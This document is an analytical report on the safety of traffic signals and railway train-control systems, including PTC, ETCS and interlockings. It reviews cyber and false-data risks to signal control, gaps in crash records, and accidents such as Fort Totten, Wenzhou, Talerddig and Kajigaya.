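The safe state that protects people from crashes also gives an attacker a way to disrupt the network. An intruder can trigger it remotely by attempting a forbidden combination of signals, but a technician has to visit the cabinet to reset it. If each visit took half an hour, one crew would need about 50 hours to reset 100 junctions, and the intruder could then trigger the safe state again.

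The US government's cybersecurity team for industrial control systems had already classed one of the weaknesses as a vulnerability, and the controller's manufacturer had released a fix, but the agency's controllers still ran an older version. *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026) describes a more recent project, in which Georgia Tech researchers began in December 2025 to help the state's transport department secure its road network.

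In April 2025, outsiders tampered with pedestrian push buttons in several Silicon Valley cities and in Seattle, making them play imitations of technology executives' voices. The tampering changed the recorded messages but not the lights. However, blind pedestrians use those messages to know when to cross, and conflict monitors do not check them.

### False data and correct calculations

An attacker can disrupt traffic signals without controlling the lights, by falsifying the data the system uses. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examined the security of signals that use data broadcast by vehicles, starting with a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. According to Trend Micro's *Single Connected Car Can Trick Smart Traffic Lights Into Causing Intersection Clogging*, the researchers found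 that one vehicle sending false data could make the system treat a junction as congested.

The earlier Surtrac example shows how this can happen without any malfunction. The main road kept its green for a platoon of ten cars while three cars on the side street waited 39 seconds. If the platoon had existed only in the data, the best schedule for the real traffic would have let the side street go after 13 seconds. The optimiser would still have found the lowest delay for the traffic in its records, and the monitor would not have detected a fault because every light would have been legal.

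A second measurement, taken at the stop line, limits the harm. The false platoon would be due after 14 seconds, but the stop line would be empty. In Pittsburgh, Surtrac ended an empty green after about 4 extra seconds. With another 5 seconds for the lights to change, the side street would get its green after about 23 seconds instead of 39. This check works only if the stop-line data are genuine.

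Ordinary faults can produce false data too. If a SCATS loop is stuck on, it registers no empty time during the green, and the formula gives a saturation of 100% on an empty road. SCATS may detect this fault because the loop also counts almost no vehicles, which can set off the low-flow alarm. False readings within the usual range would not set off that alarm.

With rule-based control, engineers can calculate beforehand how far a false reading could move the timings. SCOOT and SCATS change timings in small steps, so a single bad reading has little effect, although a long series of them can add up. A neural network has no short formula for calculating the effect of a false reading. The learned policy that failed at Bullhead City in the Sim2Signal tests had readings that were incomplete but not false. Engineers could put similar limits on each change a learned policy makes, but this would remove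 some of the freedom that is meant to make it better than SCOOT or SCATS.

### Missing records

There is no common register of traffic signal failures. In New Zealand, each road authority, usually a local council, normally keeps its own outage records. The national transport agency, NZTA (2026), told a member of the public that it had never analysed whether outages affect the number of crashes and had no plans to combine signal status with its crash data.

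The country's crash database has one code for traffic signals that were damaged, removed or malfunctioning, and another for signals that were off. A fault that showed green to conflicting streams of traffic would get the same code as a pole that a lorry had knocked over. The database records whether the bells at a railway crossing were working, but the equivalent entry for a road junction shows only that it has traffic signals.

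NZTA has a log of flashing and dark signals, so a researcher could match it to crashes by time and place, but most outages are too small for this to reveal much. The table is based on the assumptions that each junction normally has two crashes a year, evenly spread, and that the New York failure lasted three hours.

| Failure | Junctions | Duration | Crashes expected at the normal rate | Chance of no crashes if the risk doubled |
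|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2006 | 4 | 4 days | 0.09 | 84% |
| New York | 600 | 3 hours | 0.4 | 44% |
| Montgomery County, 2009 | 750 | 47 hours | 8 | Almost zero |

The absence of reported accidents in Los Angeles and New York is therefore weak evidence that the failures were safe. Montgomery County's failure was large enough that a doubling of the crash risk would have been detectable, but not an increase of a quarter, which would have meant two more crashes. About 25 failures the size of New York's would bring the expected number of crashes to ten, enough to distinguish a doubling from chance. A researcher would have to collect records of these failures from many cities, which may define an outage differently in their logs.

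Poor records also make intrusions harder to find. To a driver, a signal that an intruder has altered looks the same as one with a faulty detector. If a technician restarts the equipment and the problem goes away, the city may never learn which one caused it.

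## What Positive Train Control and ETCS have and have not prevented

Railways keep better records of their failures than cities do of faulty traffic signals. National investigators examine serious accidents, and onboard recorders show when the brakes came on. Much of this evidence concerns Positive Train Control (PTC), which US law requires on many main lines, and the European Train Control System (ETCS). Both systems brake a train when its driver fails to slow down in time, but they don't help much if the equipment is off or the rails are too slippery for the brakes to work.

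### From movement authority to braking

ETCS gives each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a particular point. The target speed at that point is zero. A lower speed limit on the way, at a junction for example, sets another target. The on-board computer works backwards from each target to find how fast the train may go and still slow down in time. For a constant deceleration a, the highest speed at a distance d before the target is

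v = √(vₜ² + 2ad)

where vₜ is the target speed. A graph of v against d is called a braking curve. If the brakes slow a train by 0.7 m/s², it may do 95 km/h when it is 500 metres from a stop, or 108 km/h when it is 500 metres from a 50 km/h limit.

For a stop, the same formula gives a braking distance of v²/2a. At 160 km/h, or 44.4 m/s, this is 44.4²/1.4, about 1,410 metres. Allowing 5 seconds for the driver to react and the brakes to take effect adds 222 metres, for a total of about 1,630. A driver can rarely see a red signal from that far away, so the warning has to come from an earlier signal or a display in the cab.

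ETCS gives several warnings before it brakes. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) timed these warnings in test runs on the Cambrian lines in Wales for its report *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026).

| What the driver sees or hears | Seconds before the brakes apply |
|---|---|
| The speed dial turns white and grey, with two tones | 14 to 15 |
| A small box appears and starts to grow | About 11 |
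| The dial turns yellow, with a warble | About 9 |
| The marker for the permitted speed starts to fall | 5 to 6 |
| The marker turns orange | About 1 |

Training documents described the orange stage as the driver's last chance to avoid an intervention, but RAIB found that it came too late for the driver to do so. ETCS then cuts the power and applies the full service brake, which it releases once the train's speed is far enough below the curve. If the speed exceeds the curve by a larger margin, ETCS applies the emergency brake until the train stops, and the driver needs the signaller's permission to continue.

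PTC also warns the driver first and then brakes, according to congressional testimony by Sumwalt (2018), then chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The law requires PTC to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering track workers' zones, and trains running through a switch in the wrong position.

### Chatsworth, Ladbroke Grove and Santiago de Compostela

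On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and ran head-on into a freight train, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been exchanging text messages. The following month, Congress passed a law requiring PTC by the end of 2015. The NTSB had by then been investigating such accidents for almost 40 years. Its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) lists a 1969 collision of two commuter trains at Darien, Connecticut, as the first.

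The railroads asked for more time, citing expense and technical complications (CNN, 2019). Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020. On 29 December 2020, the regulator announced that PTC was in place on every line where it was required. Those lines now total nearly 59,000 route miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). They include main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger trains, and busy freight lines that carry chemicals poisonous to inhale. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* (Rush and Moscoso, 2026) gives a slightly lower mileage, equal to just over 40% of the US network.

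In Britain's worst recent collision, a train also passed a red signal. On 5 October 1999, a local train leaving Paddington station in London ran through the signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an express almost head-on, killing 31 people. An alarm sounded in the cab at warning and red signals, but a driver could cancel it and carry on. The government had already ordered the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that passes certain red signals or approaches them too fast. TPWS is simpler than ETCS and checks a train only at particular places. It was in use across the network by the end of 2003. A public inquiry recommended ETCS for the fastest lines as well, but RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes universal automatic train protection in the UK as "a very long way off".

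A train derailed at Santiago de Compostela in Spain on 24 July 2013 after entering an 80 km/h curve at 179 km/h. About 80 people died. The driver had been on the phone to the conductor. ETCS was switched off on the train, and the ETCS equipment on the track ended before the curve. An older system was working, but it did not enforce the curve's speed limit. Slowing from 200 km/h to 80 km/h at 0.7 m/s² takes about 1,850 metres, so a braking curve for the bend would have triggered a warning long before the train reached it. Soon after the accident, the track company installed beacons that let the older system force trains to slow down there.

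The European Union adopted ETCS mainly so that trains could cross borders without carrying a different protection system for each country, not in response to any of these accidents. EU law requires ETCS on the most important routes by 2030 and on a wider network by 2050. The European Court of Auditors found in 2017 that it covered only 8% of the main corridors, and in the early 2020s it still covered only around 14% of the core network.

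### Counting accidents that did not happen

The NTSB lists more than 150 accidents over 50 years that PTC could have prevented. They killed about 300 people, a twelfth of them at Chatsworth, and injured 6,800. That is about three accidents and six deaths a year. These figures are an estimate of the possible benefit if PTC had worked every time.

Deaths are a poor measure of whether PTC has delivered that benefit. If an accident as bad as Chatsworth happened once every 15 years on average, there would be a 67% chance of seeing none in the six years since the railroads finished installing PTC, even if it had changed nothing. A count of all preventable accidents is more useful. At the old rate, there would have been about 18 in six years, and the probability of nine or fewer would be 1.5%, so a halving would be hard to attribute to chance. The comparison would still need care, because the NTSB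 chooses which accidents to investigate and some lines had PTC years before 2020.

The overall US accident rate is easier to find but less informative about PTC. Rush and Moscoso, who work for the freight railroads' trade association, report that it has fallen by 31% since 2005. The rate of accidents caused by bad track, which PTC is not designed to prevent, fell by 49%. The rate of accidents caused by human error, which PTC does address, fell less. Many of those accidents happen at low speed in yards, where PTC generally does not operate. In 2025 alone, five years after PTC was complete, the overall rate fell by 14%, according to the Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025*. Changes of that size from other causes could easily hide the effect of PTC or be mistaken for it.

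Railroads also report how often PTC braked a train when it is reasonable to assume that this prevented an accident, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024). These reports come closest to measuring the accidents PTC prevents, but the railroad has to judge what would have happened otherwise, and the driver might have braked a second later.

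According to industry estimates, the risk in Britain from trains passing red signals fell by around 90% in the years after TPWS was introduced, yet drivers still pass roughly 300 red signals a year. The number of incidents has fallen much less than the risk because TPWS often stops a train after the signal but before it reaches another train's path. The risk estimate depends on a model that assumes TPWS works as designed, but the accident record is consistent with it. RAIB's chief inspector called the 2024 collision at Talerddig the first fatal one between trains in more than 25 years. That description leaves out Great Heck in 2001, where a car on the line derailed a passenger train before the trains collided.

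### When PTC is unavailable

Before a train leaves, its PTC equipment has to start up, load its data and connect to the railroad's computers. In 2023 this initialisation failed on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, or three trains a day across the country. At least eight wider outages each affected several trains. These numbers are small for a network of this size, but a train whose PTC fails to initialise generally may not depart, so even a safe failure can strand passengers and hold up freight.

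In October 2024, the regulator proposed letting trains run with speed limits for 24 hours after a wider outage. After that, they would have to slow to restricted speed, at which a driver must be able to stop within half the visible distance. Railroads supported the change, but unions feared it would reduce safety or delay repairs. The two-stage limit is a sensible compromise because it keeps trains moving but makes a long outage expensive for the railroad. As recently as 5 December 2025, two Florida railways asked permission to run trains during a PTC outage, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate*.

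Faults can also develop during a trip, and crews sometimes have to disable, or "cut out", the equipment. The quarterly reports list these cut-outs separately from malfunctions and failures to initialise, and identify whether the fault was on the train, beside the track, in the communications or in the central office. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, used railroads' fault data to model the delays that faults cause, and found that PTC can significantly disrupt operations when it stops or slows trains unnecessarily.

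### Collisions at restricted speed

Trains can also collide while PTC is working. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 in which crews appear to have disobeyed restricted-speed rules or related signals. One derailed a passenger train and injured people on board.

Restricted speed is never more than 20 mph, but the safe speed may be much lower. If a crew can see only 20 car lengths of clear track around a bend, they must be able to stop within 10. In what the regulator calls Restricted Mode, PTC typically enforces only the upper limit. It does not detect standing rail cars or a misaligned switch, or account for fog or wet leaves. Investigators found that some crews treated the speed PTC allowed as a safe speed.

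Five of the seven trains hit something at 20 mph or less, which the upper limit alone would have permitted. The other two were going 27 and 30 mph, so PTC was presumably not enforcing the limit on them. The NTSB wants railroads to get more out of PTC. Its chair called the system "a safety win" but said more had to be done, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control to the next level*.

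### Talerddig

The Cambrian lines, which are mostly single track with passing loops, have run under ETCS since 2011. On the evening of 21 October 2024, a westbound train was due to stop in the loop at Talerddig while an eastbound train passed. ETCS applied the full service brake at 91 km/h, about 640 metres before the stopping point. On good rails, the brakes slow this type of train by about 0.88 m/s², which would have stopped it in roughly 360 metres. On the rails that evening, the train slowed by an average of only 0.32 m/s² and passed the stopping point at 54 km/h. ETCS had also applied the emergency brake by then, but on these trains it adds no braking force beyond the full service brake.

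Beyond the loop, the line drops at 1 in 56. Gravity accelerates a train on that slope by about 0.18 m/s², and braking from the sliding wheels could at most cancel this. The train ran 1,080 metres past its stopping point with the brakes fully on and hit the eastbound train at 39 km/h. One passenger died and four people were seriously injured.

Trains carry sand to improve their grip, and RAIB's simulations showed that a working automatic sander would have prevented the collision. The sander failed, probably because of electrical faults. Staff had tested it the day before, but the test button used a separate circuit that bypassed those faults, so sand came out as usual. The driver also had an emergency sander but did not think to use it.

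The rails approaching the loop were slippery, but no more than is common there in October. ETCS calculated its braking curves for normal grip, and its designers expected drivers to adapt when grip was very low. The project's safety argument relied heavily on those curves. British signals normally have 180 metres of clear track beyond them, called an overlap, in case a driver misjudges the braking. At Talerddig the overlap was only 81 metres, because the project had obtained an exemption on the grounds that ETCS would supervise every train continuously.

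A seven-page risk assessment for the whole route quoted a maximum rate of two in a billion per train per hour for a train exceeding its permitted speed or distance. If the operator's 24 trains of this type each ran 5,000 hours a year, that would mean one such event in about 4,000 years, but the overrun at Talerddig came after 13 years. The figure may be reasonable for faults in the ETCS equipment, but it cannot apply to a train whose wheels are sliding. A full overlap would not have been long enough, since the train would have needed about another 350 metres to stop even if it had kept slowing at the rate it did before the marker. RAIB thinks a detailed assessment of the site might have led to a longer overlap or a lower approach speed.

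This also limits how far ETCS could make up for a learned driving system that approached a stop too fast. It can trigger full braking whether a person or software is driving, but the train stops in time only if the rails provide the grip assumed in the braking curve.

The warnings may have contributed. The limit fell from 130 km/h to 115, then 95, then 50 at the loop, and RAIB's tests showed that an intervention for one limit could hide the first warnings for the next. The driver released the brakes and coasted for about 5.5 seconds, probably starting 6 to 7 seconds after the first warning for the 50 km/h limit was due. The yellow warning was due at about the time the coasting began, but the driver may not have received it. Of the 16 earlier trains RAIB compared, all five that had to stop in the loop kept braking at that point, while the 11 taking the faster track through it released their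 brakes, as this driver did. Without the coasting, the train would have stopped about 30 metres past the marker, still inside the loop. Britain's rail regulator had raised concerns about closely spaced limits when the system was first tested, and RAIB found no record of a formal response.

ETCS was also intervening far more often than the operator knew. It braked the other train involved in the collision 17 times in the 21 days before the accident. Transport for Wales lacked the software to read the ETCS recorder, so its managers looked for signs of interventions in the ordinary train recorder and missed many of them. Each intervention probably prevented nothing worse than slight speeding, but together they were a warning that drivers were often braking late, which matters most when the rails are slippery.

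This route has had other problems besides poor grip. In 2017 the Cambrian system lost its data on temporary speed limits, a failure investigated in RAIB's *Cambrian Coast line* (2019). RAIB is now investigating a wrong-side failure of ETCS near Welshpool on 15 September 2026. Supervising a train's speed also does not protect it from a broken rail. That is the suspected cause of the derailment at Adamuz in southern Spain in January 2026, when a high-speed train left the track and collided with an oncoming train, killing more than 40 people.

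### Cost and delay

The economic case against PTC was strong from the start. When the US regulator issued its rules in 2010, it estimated costs of $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million, so the costs were about 20 times the benefits. The NTSB's list works out to six deaths a year, or 120 over 20 years, so even the lower cost estimate comes to about $80 million per death prevented, although PTC would also prevent about 2,700 injuries. Collisions at road crossings kill far more Americans every year, and Rush and Moscoso cite trials in which better gates and barriers cut driver violations by up to 98%.

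Supporters of PTC can fairly reply that an average over 50 years understates the risk of one very bad accident, such as a collision that releases poisonous gas in a city. But such an accident would have to be very likely or very deadly to close a gap of 20 to 1. A better argument today is that the railroads have already spent most of the money, so the case for keeping PTC running is much stronger than the case for building it was.

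The case for ETCS is broader because it replaces signals as well as adding protection. Drivers can brake later, more trains can use the same line, and the railway no longer has to maintain signals beside the track. But the European Court of Auditors estimated that equipping the wider network could cost up to €190 billion by 2050, and a railway gets few of these benefits until both the line and the trains are equipped.

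Delays in installing train control have also led to deaths. Between the 2008 law and the completion of PTC, the NTSB investigated at least 22 accidents that PTC could have prevented, which killed 29 people. In Britain, trains have taken junctions far too fast at least six times since 2022. At Spital Junction near Peterborough, two trains reached the turn at two to three times the permitted speed, and the first almost overturned. RAIB's chief inspector warned that the lack of deaths so far does not show that the risk is low.

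Railways can reduce this risk with partial protection as well as by installing full ETCS faster. TPWS covered Britain's network within a few years, and a few beacons were enough to enforce the speed limit at Santiago. Partial protection leaves gaps, as the junction incidents show, but a railway can extend it to dangerous curves and junctions long before it can afford to replace all its signals.

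## Accidents and near misses caused by automatic train control

At Talerddig, ETCS applied the brakes, but the rails were too slippery for the train to stop. In other accidents the control equipment created the danger, for example by sending a train into an occupied section or driving it the wrong way. Some of these accidents happened because engineers had written a wrong or incomplete rule, and others because the equipment applied a correct rule to false information. The difference matters for learned control because it would replace some of the rules but still depend on the same track circuits, cables and databases.

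### Fort Totten: an occupied track that looked empty

Shortly before 5 p.m. on 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station in Washington. The rear car of the stationary train pushed into the front car of the moving one and destroyed about 63 feet of passenger space, or about 84% of the front car's length. Nine people on the moving train died, including its operator, and 52 people went to hospital. The NTSB estimated the damage to the trains at $12 million.

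The stationary train, number 214, was in block B2-304. The track circuit showed the block as vacant because spurious pulses from the circuit's own transmitter had reached the receiver. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the transit authority that runs Metrorail, traces the pulses to parasitic oscillation, an unwanted signal from the transmitter's power transistors. After the collision, investigators found that the relay still showed the block as vacant with both trains standing on it.

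The circuit had failed to detect almost every train since 17 June. If a train passed every six minutes for 18 hours a day, about 900 would have passed in five days. Each undetected train presumably lost its speed commands on entering the block, but most had enough momentum to reach the next one, where the commands resumed. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 200 metres to stop from 72 km/h but only 50 metres from 36 km/h, so slow trains were in the most danger of stopping inside the block.

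On 22 June, train 214 was following another train and stopped in the block because it did not have enough momentum to leave it. Train 112, behind it, kept receiving speed commands until impact. The operator of train 112 applied the emergency brakes after the stationary train came into view, but too late to prevent the collision.

The rule for spacing trains was correct throughout. Given an empty block, the equipment should have let train 112 proceed, and it did.

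### The test that technicians did not know about

Metrorail had received a warning four years earlier, in June 2005, when a track circuit between Rosslyn and Foggy Bottom stations stopped detecting trains. Operators avoided two collisions by braking when they saw a train ahead.

Technicians check a track circuit with a shunt, a conductor laid across the rails to imitate a train's axles. If the circuit works, the relay drops. Metrorail's investigation of the 2005 incidents found that a faulty circuit could pass this test with the shunt at either end but fail with it in the middle. The existing instructions allowed a single shunt near the transmitter. On 19 June 2005 the authority issued a bulletin that required a second shunt in the middle.

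After Fort Totten, the NTSB interviewed five train control technicians and a supervisor. All six had worked at Metrorail in 2005, and none knew about the bulletin. This mattered because crews had two good chances to find the fault. On 17 June 2009 one crew replaced the impedance bond at B2-304, which connects the circuit's cables to the rails, and staff tested the circuit again the next day. In the NTSB's tests, the circuit consistently failed to detect a shunt placed in its middle. The leader of the installation crew said the crew had used three shunts, but the NTSB's results suggest that none was in the middle.

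The authority already had a procedure that was supposed to prevent this. After a fatal collision at Shady Grove in 1996, the NTSB told the authority to make staff sign for new instructions, and in 1997 it accepted the authority's response. The authority kept the signatures for only two years, so by 2009 it could not show whether the technicians had received the 2005 bulletin. Even a complete set of signatures would not have shown whether technicians followed the bulletin, and a supervisor would have learned more by watching a few track circuit tests.

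The control centre's computer had also recorded the missed trains. A simple rule could have found the fault in those records, because a train that leaves one block and appears two blocks further on must have passed through the block between. After the 2005 incidents, engineers had written a program to search for circuits that lost trains, but they ran it only periodically, and this fault was five days old when the accident happened. Within a month of the accident, investigators called for a continuous check that would raise an alarm as soon as a circuit lost a train.

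Technicians searching for faults like the one in B2-304 found parasitic oscillation in the transmitters of 208 track circuits, about 7% of the 3,000 on the system. In 82 of these the receiver also oscillated, and eight had a signal strong enough to need correction under the authority's limit. The authority left the others in service. The NTSB considered the remaining oscillation an unacceptable risk and recommended removing every module of that generation. Its position was stronger because the new test was not yet part of regular maintenance and a circuit that passed once could deteriorate later.

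Investigators also found corroded junction boxes and loose telephone wires beside the track, which could have given a signal another path around the rails. The NTSB found that the probable causes were the failure of the track circuit modules and the authority's failure to make the 2005 test standard practice. It also criticised the manufacturer for supplying no maintenance plan that would detect spurious signals. Metrorail's operators drove the trains manually for years afterwards.

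### Wenzhou and Shin-Sugita: equipment that kept old information

Two years after Fort Totten, a high-speed train ran into another on a viaduct near Wenzhou in eastern China. The signalling again showed an occupied section as empty, but this time because of a design decision.

On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning blew a fuse in the equipment that collected track circuit data for the signals. According to the Chinese government's investigation, published that December, the equipment kept sending the last state it had recorded, from when the track section was empty, and did not report that it had stopped receiving data. The signals therefore stayed green after a train entered the section.

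The lightning had also damaged the link to a track circuit, which caused automatic protection to stop the train there. The driver spent more than seven minutes trying to restart it under the rules for driving on sight. It had just started to move when the train behind hit it at 99 km/h. Forty people died and 172 were injured.

More than half an hour before the collision, a station display showed a section as occupied when no train was there, and dispatchers realised that their screens did not match the track. They put nearby stations under local control but still let the second train leave. Investigators blamed them for this, and blamed the design institute and the railway ministry for putting the equipment into use without a proper review. The design fault was the more basic failure, because dispatchers had to work out from conflicting displays that the data were false, whereas the equipment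 could have treated missing data as an occupied track and shown a red signal.

Old information also caused a driverless train to run backwards in Yokohama. At 8.15 p.m. on 1 June 2019, the train, carrying 25 passengers, was due to leave Shin-Sugita, the end of the Kanazawa Seaside Line. It left on time but in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track, injuring 17 people.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traces the accident to a broken cable. The cable carried the command for the train's new direction to the motor controllers. When the command did not arrive, the controllers used the direction in their memory, which was the one in which the train had come in. Such a memory may be useful on a moving train, where a momentary break in the signal should not disturb the motors, but the stored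 direction is always wrong at a terminus because the train has to reverse.

The station equipment could have stopped the departure if it had detected the broken cable. Before each departure, the equipment received a report from the train that the direction was set. But the train's computer based this report on a different circuit, which selected which end's driving desk was in use. That circuit was working, so the report was positive. The motor controllers received no command, and no other device checked whether the train was moving backwards.

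The cable had broken because its bundle rubbed against a stainless steel edge until the insulation wore through. The vehicle manufacturer had not protected the bundle properly, and nobody inspected it after the wiring was finished. The Japan Transport Safety Board was less certain why the design allowed a broken cable to have this effect. It thought the operator, the vehicle manufacturer and the supplier of the control devices had probably not made clear enough who was designing what, so nobody noticed the gap between the motor controllers and the report to the station.

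Many control systems can safely keep the last value when a new one doesn't arrive. In SCOOT, for example, the signals keep their stored timings if the computer misses a decision. On a railway, a stored value is safe only if it remains safe when the situation changes. At Wenzhou, the stored value was "vacant", which allowed a collision, whereas "occupied" would have delayed trains.

### Data lost during a change of state

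Three other failures happened when software moved from one state to another: during a restart on the Cambrian lines, on a partly converted metro line in Singapore, and during a switch to a backup computer in Hong Kong.

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no lineside signs for temporary speed limits. ETCS sends the limits to each train, which displays them to the driver and enforces them. On the evening of 19 October 2017, the signalling computer restarted automatically and did not reload the temporary limits, although the signaller's screen showed them as loaded. Four trains ran without the limits the next morning before a driver reported that one was missing from the cab display.

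Nobody was hurt, but one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where a temporary limit of 30 km/h was meant to give people enough time to cross. If they could see a train from 200 metres away, they would have had 24 seconds at 30 km/h and only 9 at 80. The train's own equipment correctly enforced the limits it had received. Britain's rail investigators found that the safety of the system depended on an independent check that the data had loaded. The designer expected signallers to do this by looking at the screen, but that night the screen did not show what the computer was sending to trains, so the check could not reveal the fault.

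Two trains collided at Joo Koon station in Singapore on 15 November 2017 after the signalling system lost information about the length of one of them. Engineers were replacing the signalling on the East West Line, and trains ran between sections with the old and new systems. The first train stopped at the station with a fault, and the second stopped about 11 metres behind it. About half a minute later, the second train moved forward automatically and hit the first at roughly 16 km/h, injuring 38 people.

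According to the operator, the transport authority and the supplier, Thales, the first train had passed a faulty part of the old signalling. Because the old and new software were incompatible, the train lost its protective "bubble", a zone around it that other trains may not enter. The system then registered the six-car train as having only three cars. Each car was about 23 metres long, so the system left out about 70 metres of the train, and the second train's equipment calculated that it had room to move forward. This explanation comes from organisations that ran or supplied the system, not from an independent investigation, but it fits the train's behaviour. A safer design would have assumed the longest possible train whenever the length was in doubt. The authority then separated the new section from the rest of the line until the whole line could use the new system.

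In the early hours of 18 March 2019, two trains collided at a crossover near Central station in Hong Kong during a test of new signalling for the metro's Tsuen Wan line. The line was closed to passengers. The new signalling had one main computer and two backups, and staff were practising a switch to the second backup, which was there in case a shared fault disabled the other two computers. Both drivers went to hospital.

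The government's technical investigators found that a programming error had left the second backup without the data that identified the crossover as a place where two trains could conflict, so the backup allowed one train across while another was in the way. The supplier had introduced the error in a software change and had not tested the change thoroughly enough to find it. The second backup was meant to make the railway more reliable, but it also added a state in which the system could fail, and the risk assessment did not cover that state. Simulating the switch to the second backup first, with trains at every conflicting position, could have exposed the error.

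### Kajigaya: a wrong setting for ten years

An interlocking's software may be sound while its settings for one station are wrong. Each station has its own track layout, so engineers have to enter which sections of track must be clear before each signal can show green.

One such setting covers a train that stops in an unexpected place near points. Suppose a train leaving the main track for a siding stops before its last car is clear. Its rear could still touch a train on the main track. JR East's *信号システムの条件設定に関する調査完了および調査結果について* (2026), a notice from the railway company that serves much of eastern Japan, illustrates the rule that the signal for the other train should stay red if a train has stopped where the two could touch.

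That protection was missing at Kajigaya station in Kawasaki, just outside Tokyo. Late on 5 October 2025, a trainee was driving an empty train into a siding. According to The Japan Times, the train received a signal designed to prevent excessive speed, and the trainee stopped short of the correct position. The rear of the train was left in the path of another train, bound for Shibuya with 149 passengers. The second driver tried to stop but hit the empty train and derailed it.

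Nobody was injured, but the disruption to services affected about 650,000 people. Two days after the accident, The Japan Times reported that the operator, Tokyu Railways, said automatic train control had given the second train a green light because of a setting error dating from work on the rails at the station in 2015.

Trains normally stopped fully inside the siding, so ordinary service did not test the missing condition, and the error had no effect for ten years. As at Fort Totten, part of the protection also helped cause the accident. An intervention against excessive speed led a train to stop in the one place where the interlocking did not protect it from the next train.

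The safety board could not complete its investigation within a year, so it published a progress report on 1 October 2026. Saitama Shimbun's *訓練で所定位置手前に停車*, a newspaper article on the report, adds that the empty train was deliberately driven over its speed limit as part of the trainee's instruction. The board is still examining whether the railway managed the safety of this training properly. The setting remains just as important, because a brake fault or a passenger alarm could also stop a train in the same place.

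### What Japan found at other stations

Five days after the collision, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) ordered every railway to look for similar errors. MLIT's interim report, *東急田園都市線 列車衝突事故を踏まえた緊急点検の結果（中間報告）* (2025), gives the first result: 15 of 4,760 stations had insufficient settings. That figure dates from November 2025, before JR East and JR West, two of the largest companies, had finished checking.

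The final figure is more than twice as high. MLIT's *東急田園都市線 列車衝突事故を踏まえた緊急点検結果（最終報告）* (2026) lists 36 stations, about one in 132, run by 12 of the 186 operators. Kajigaya itself is not on the list. The ministry says the operators have already made all 36 safe by altering equipment or taking other measures.

JR East found most of the affected stations after it had finished checking the drawings. By the end of October 2025, it had checked the drawings for all 899 of its stations and had begun to inspect the equipment. Its *信号システムの条件設定に関する調査状況について* (2025) reported faults at two stations, Minakami and Kumagaya. When the inspections ended in May 2026, the company had found faults at 18 stations.

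The ministry's list shows the same pattern across the country. In December 2025, MLIT's *東急田園都市線 列車衝突事故を踏まえた緊急点検結果（中間報告その３）* gave a total of 17 stations. JR East, JR Hokkaido and JR Central had checked all their drawings but were still inspecting equipment. JR East had inspected only 158 of its 865 conventional-line stations. All 19 stations added by June 2026 belonged to these three companies.

Checking the drawings was not enough, because either the engineers overlooked these errors or the equipment did not match the drawings. If any of the other operators relied mainly on drawings, more than 36 stations probably had wrong settings. Such reliance might also help explain why about 2% of JR East's stations were on the ministry's list, compared with 0.4% of all others, although large stations with many tracks also offer more opportunities for error.

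The ministry counts 19 stations for JR East, one more than the company's total. The extra one is Shibata, where the company had known since 2015 that some settings were missing. Staff there had to confirm the position of one vehicle before they moved another. JR East says it also took the necessary steps at the other 18 stations whenever a train stopped in an unexpected place. Such a procedure can work only if staff learn about the stopped train before the next one arrives. Staff at Shibata knew that the interlocking would not protect them, but staff at the other stations presumably did not know this.

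These 36 errors were present in the system but had not yet caused an accident. Their number is a weak indicator of the chance of a collision, because each error matters only when a train stops in a particular place and another train has a route past it. The ministry's list does not give the age of each error, so it is impossible to calculate how many years of operation they represent. The list does show that a long record of safe running at a station is poor evidence that its settings are right.

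Engineers could search for the fault because they knew exactly which condition each interlocking should contain. A neural network would have no such entry to compare with a drawing, so they would have to simulate a stopped train at every position at every station and see whether the network held the other train back. This test would also be useful for rule-based interlockings, because it examines what the equipment does and might have found errors that the drawings did not reveal.

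### Wrong rules and false information

The table separates the origin of each fault from the weakness that let it cause harm or remain undetected.

| Case | Origin | Why other safeguards did not catch it | Rule or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Totten, 2009 | Hardware: an oscillating transmitter | Testing: no shunt in the middle of the circuit | Correct rule, false information |
| Wenzhou, 2011 | Hardware: a blown fuse | Specification: equipment kept sending old data | Wrong rule for missing data, which produced false information |
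| Cambrian lines, 2017 | Software: data lost in a restart | Specification: the check relied on an unreliable screen | Correct rule, missing information |
| Joo Koon, 2017 | Software change: incompatible old and new versions | Testing: the combination with a faulty circuit escaped notice | Correct spacing rule, false train length |
| Tsuen Wan line, 2019 | Software change: conflict data missing from a backup | Testing: too little simulation of the switch | Incomplete rule |
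| Shin-Sugita, 2019 | Hardware: a broken cable | Specification: old direction kept, wrong circuit checked | Wrong rule for a missing command, and a false report |
| Kajigaya, 2025 | Configuration: a missing condition | Testing: no check found it in ten years | Incomplete rule |

The distinction between a rule and information is partly a matter of definition. The backup computer in Hong Kong lacked data, so its failure could count as missing information. The table lists it as an incomplete rule because the missing data described the fixed track layout, which engineers enter once, rather than a train's position, which equipment measures continually. The table counts the setting at Kajigaya as part of the rule for the same reason.

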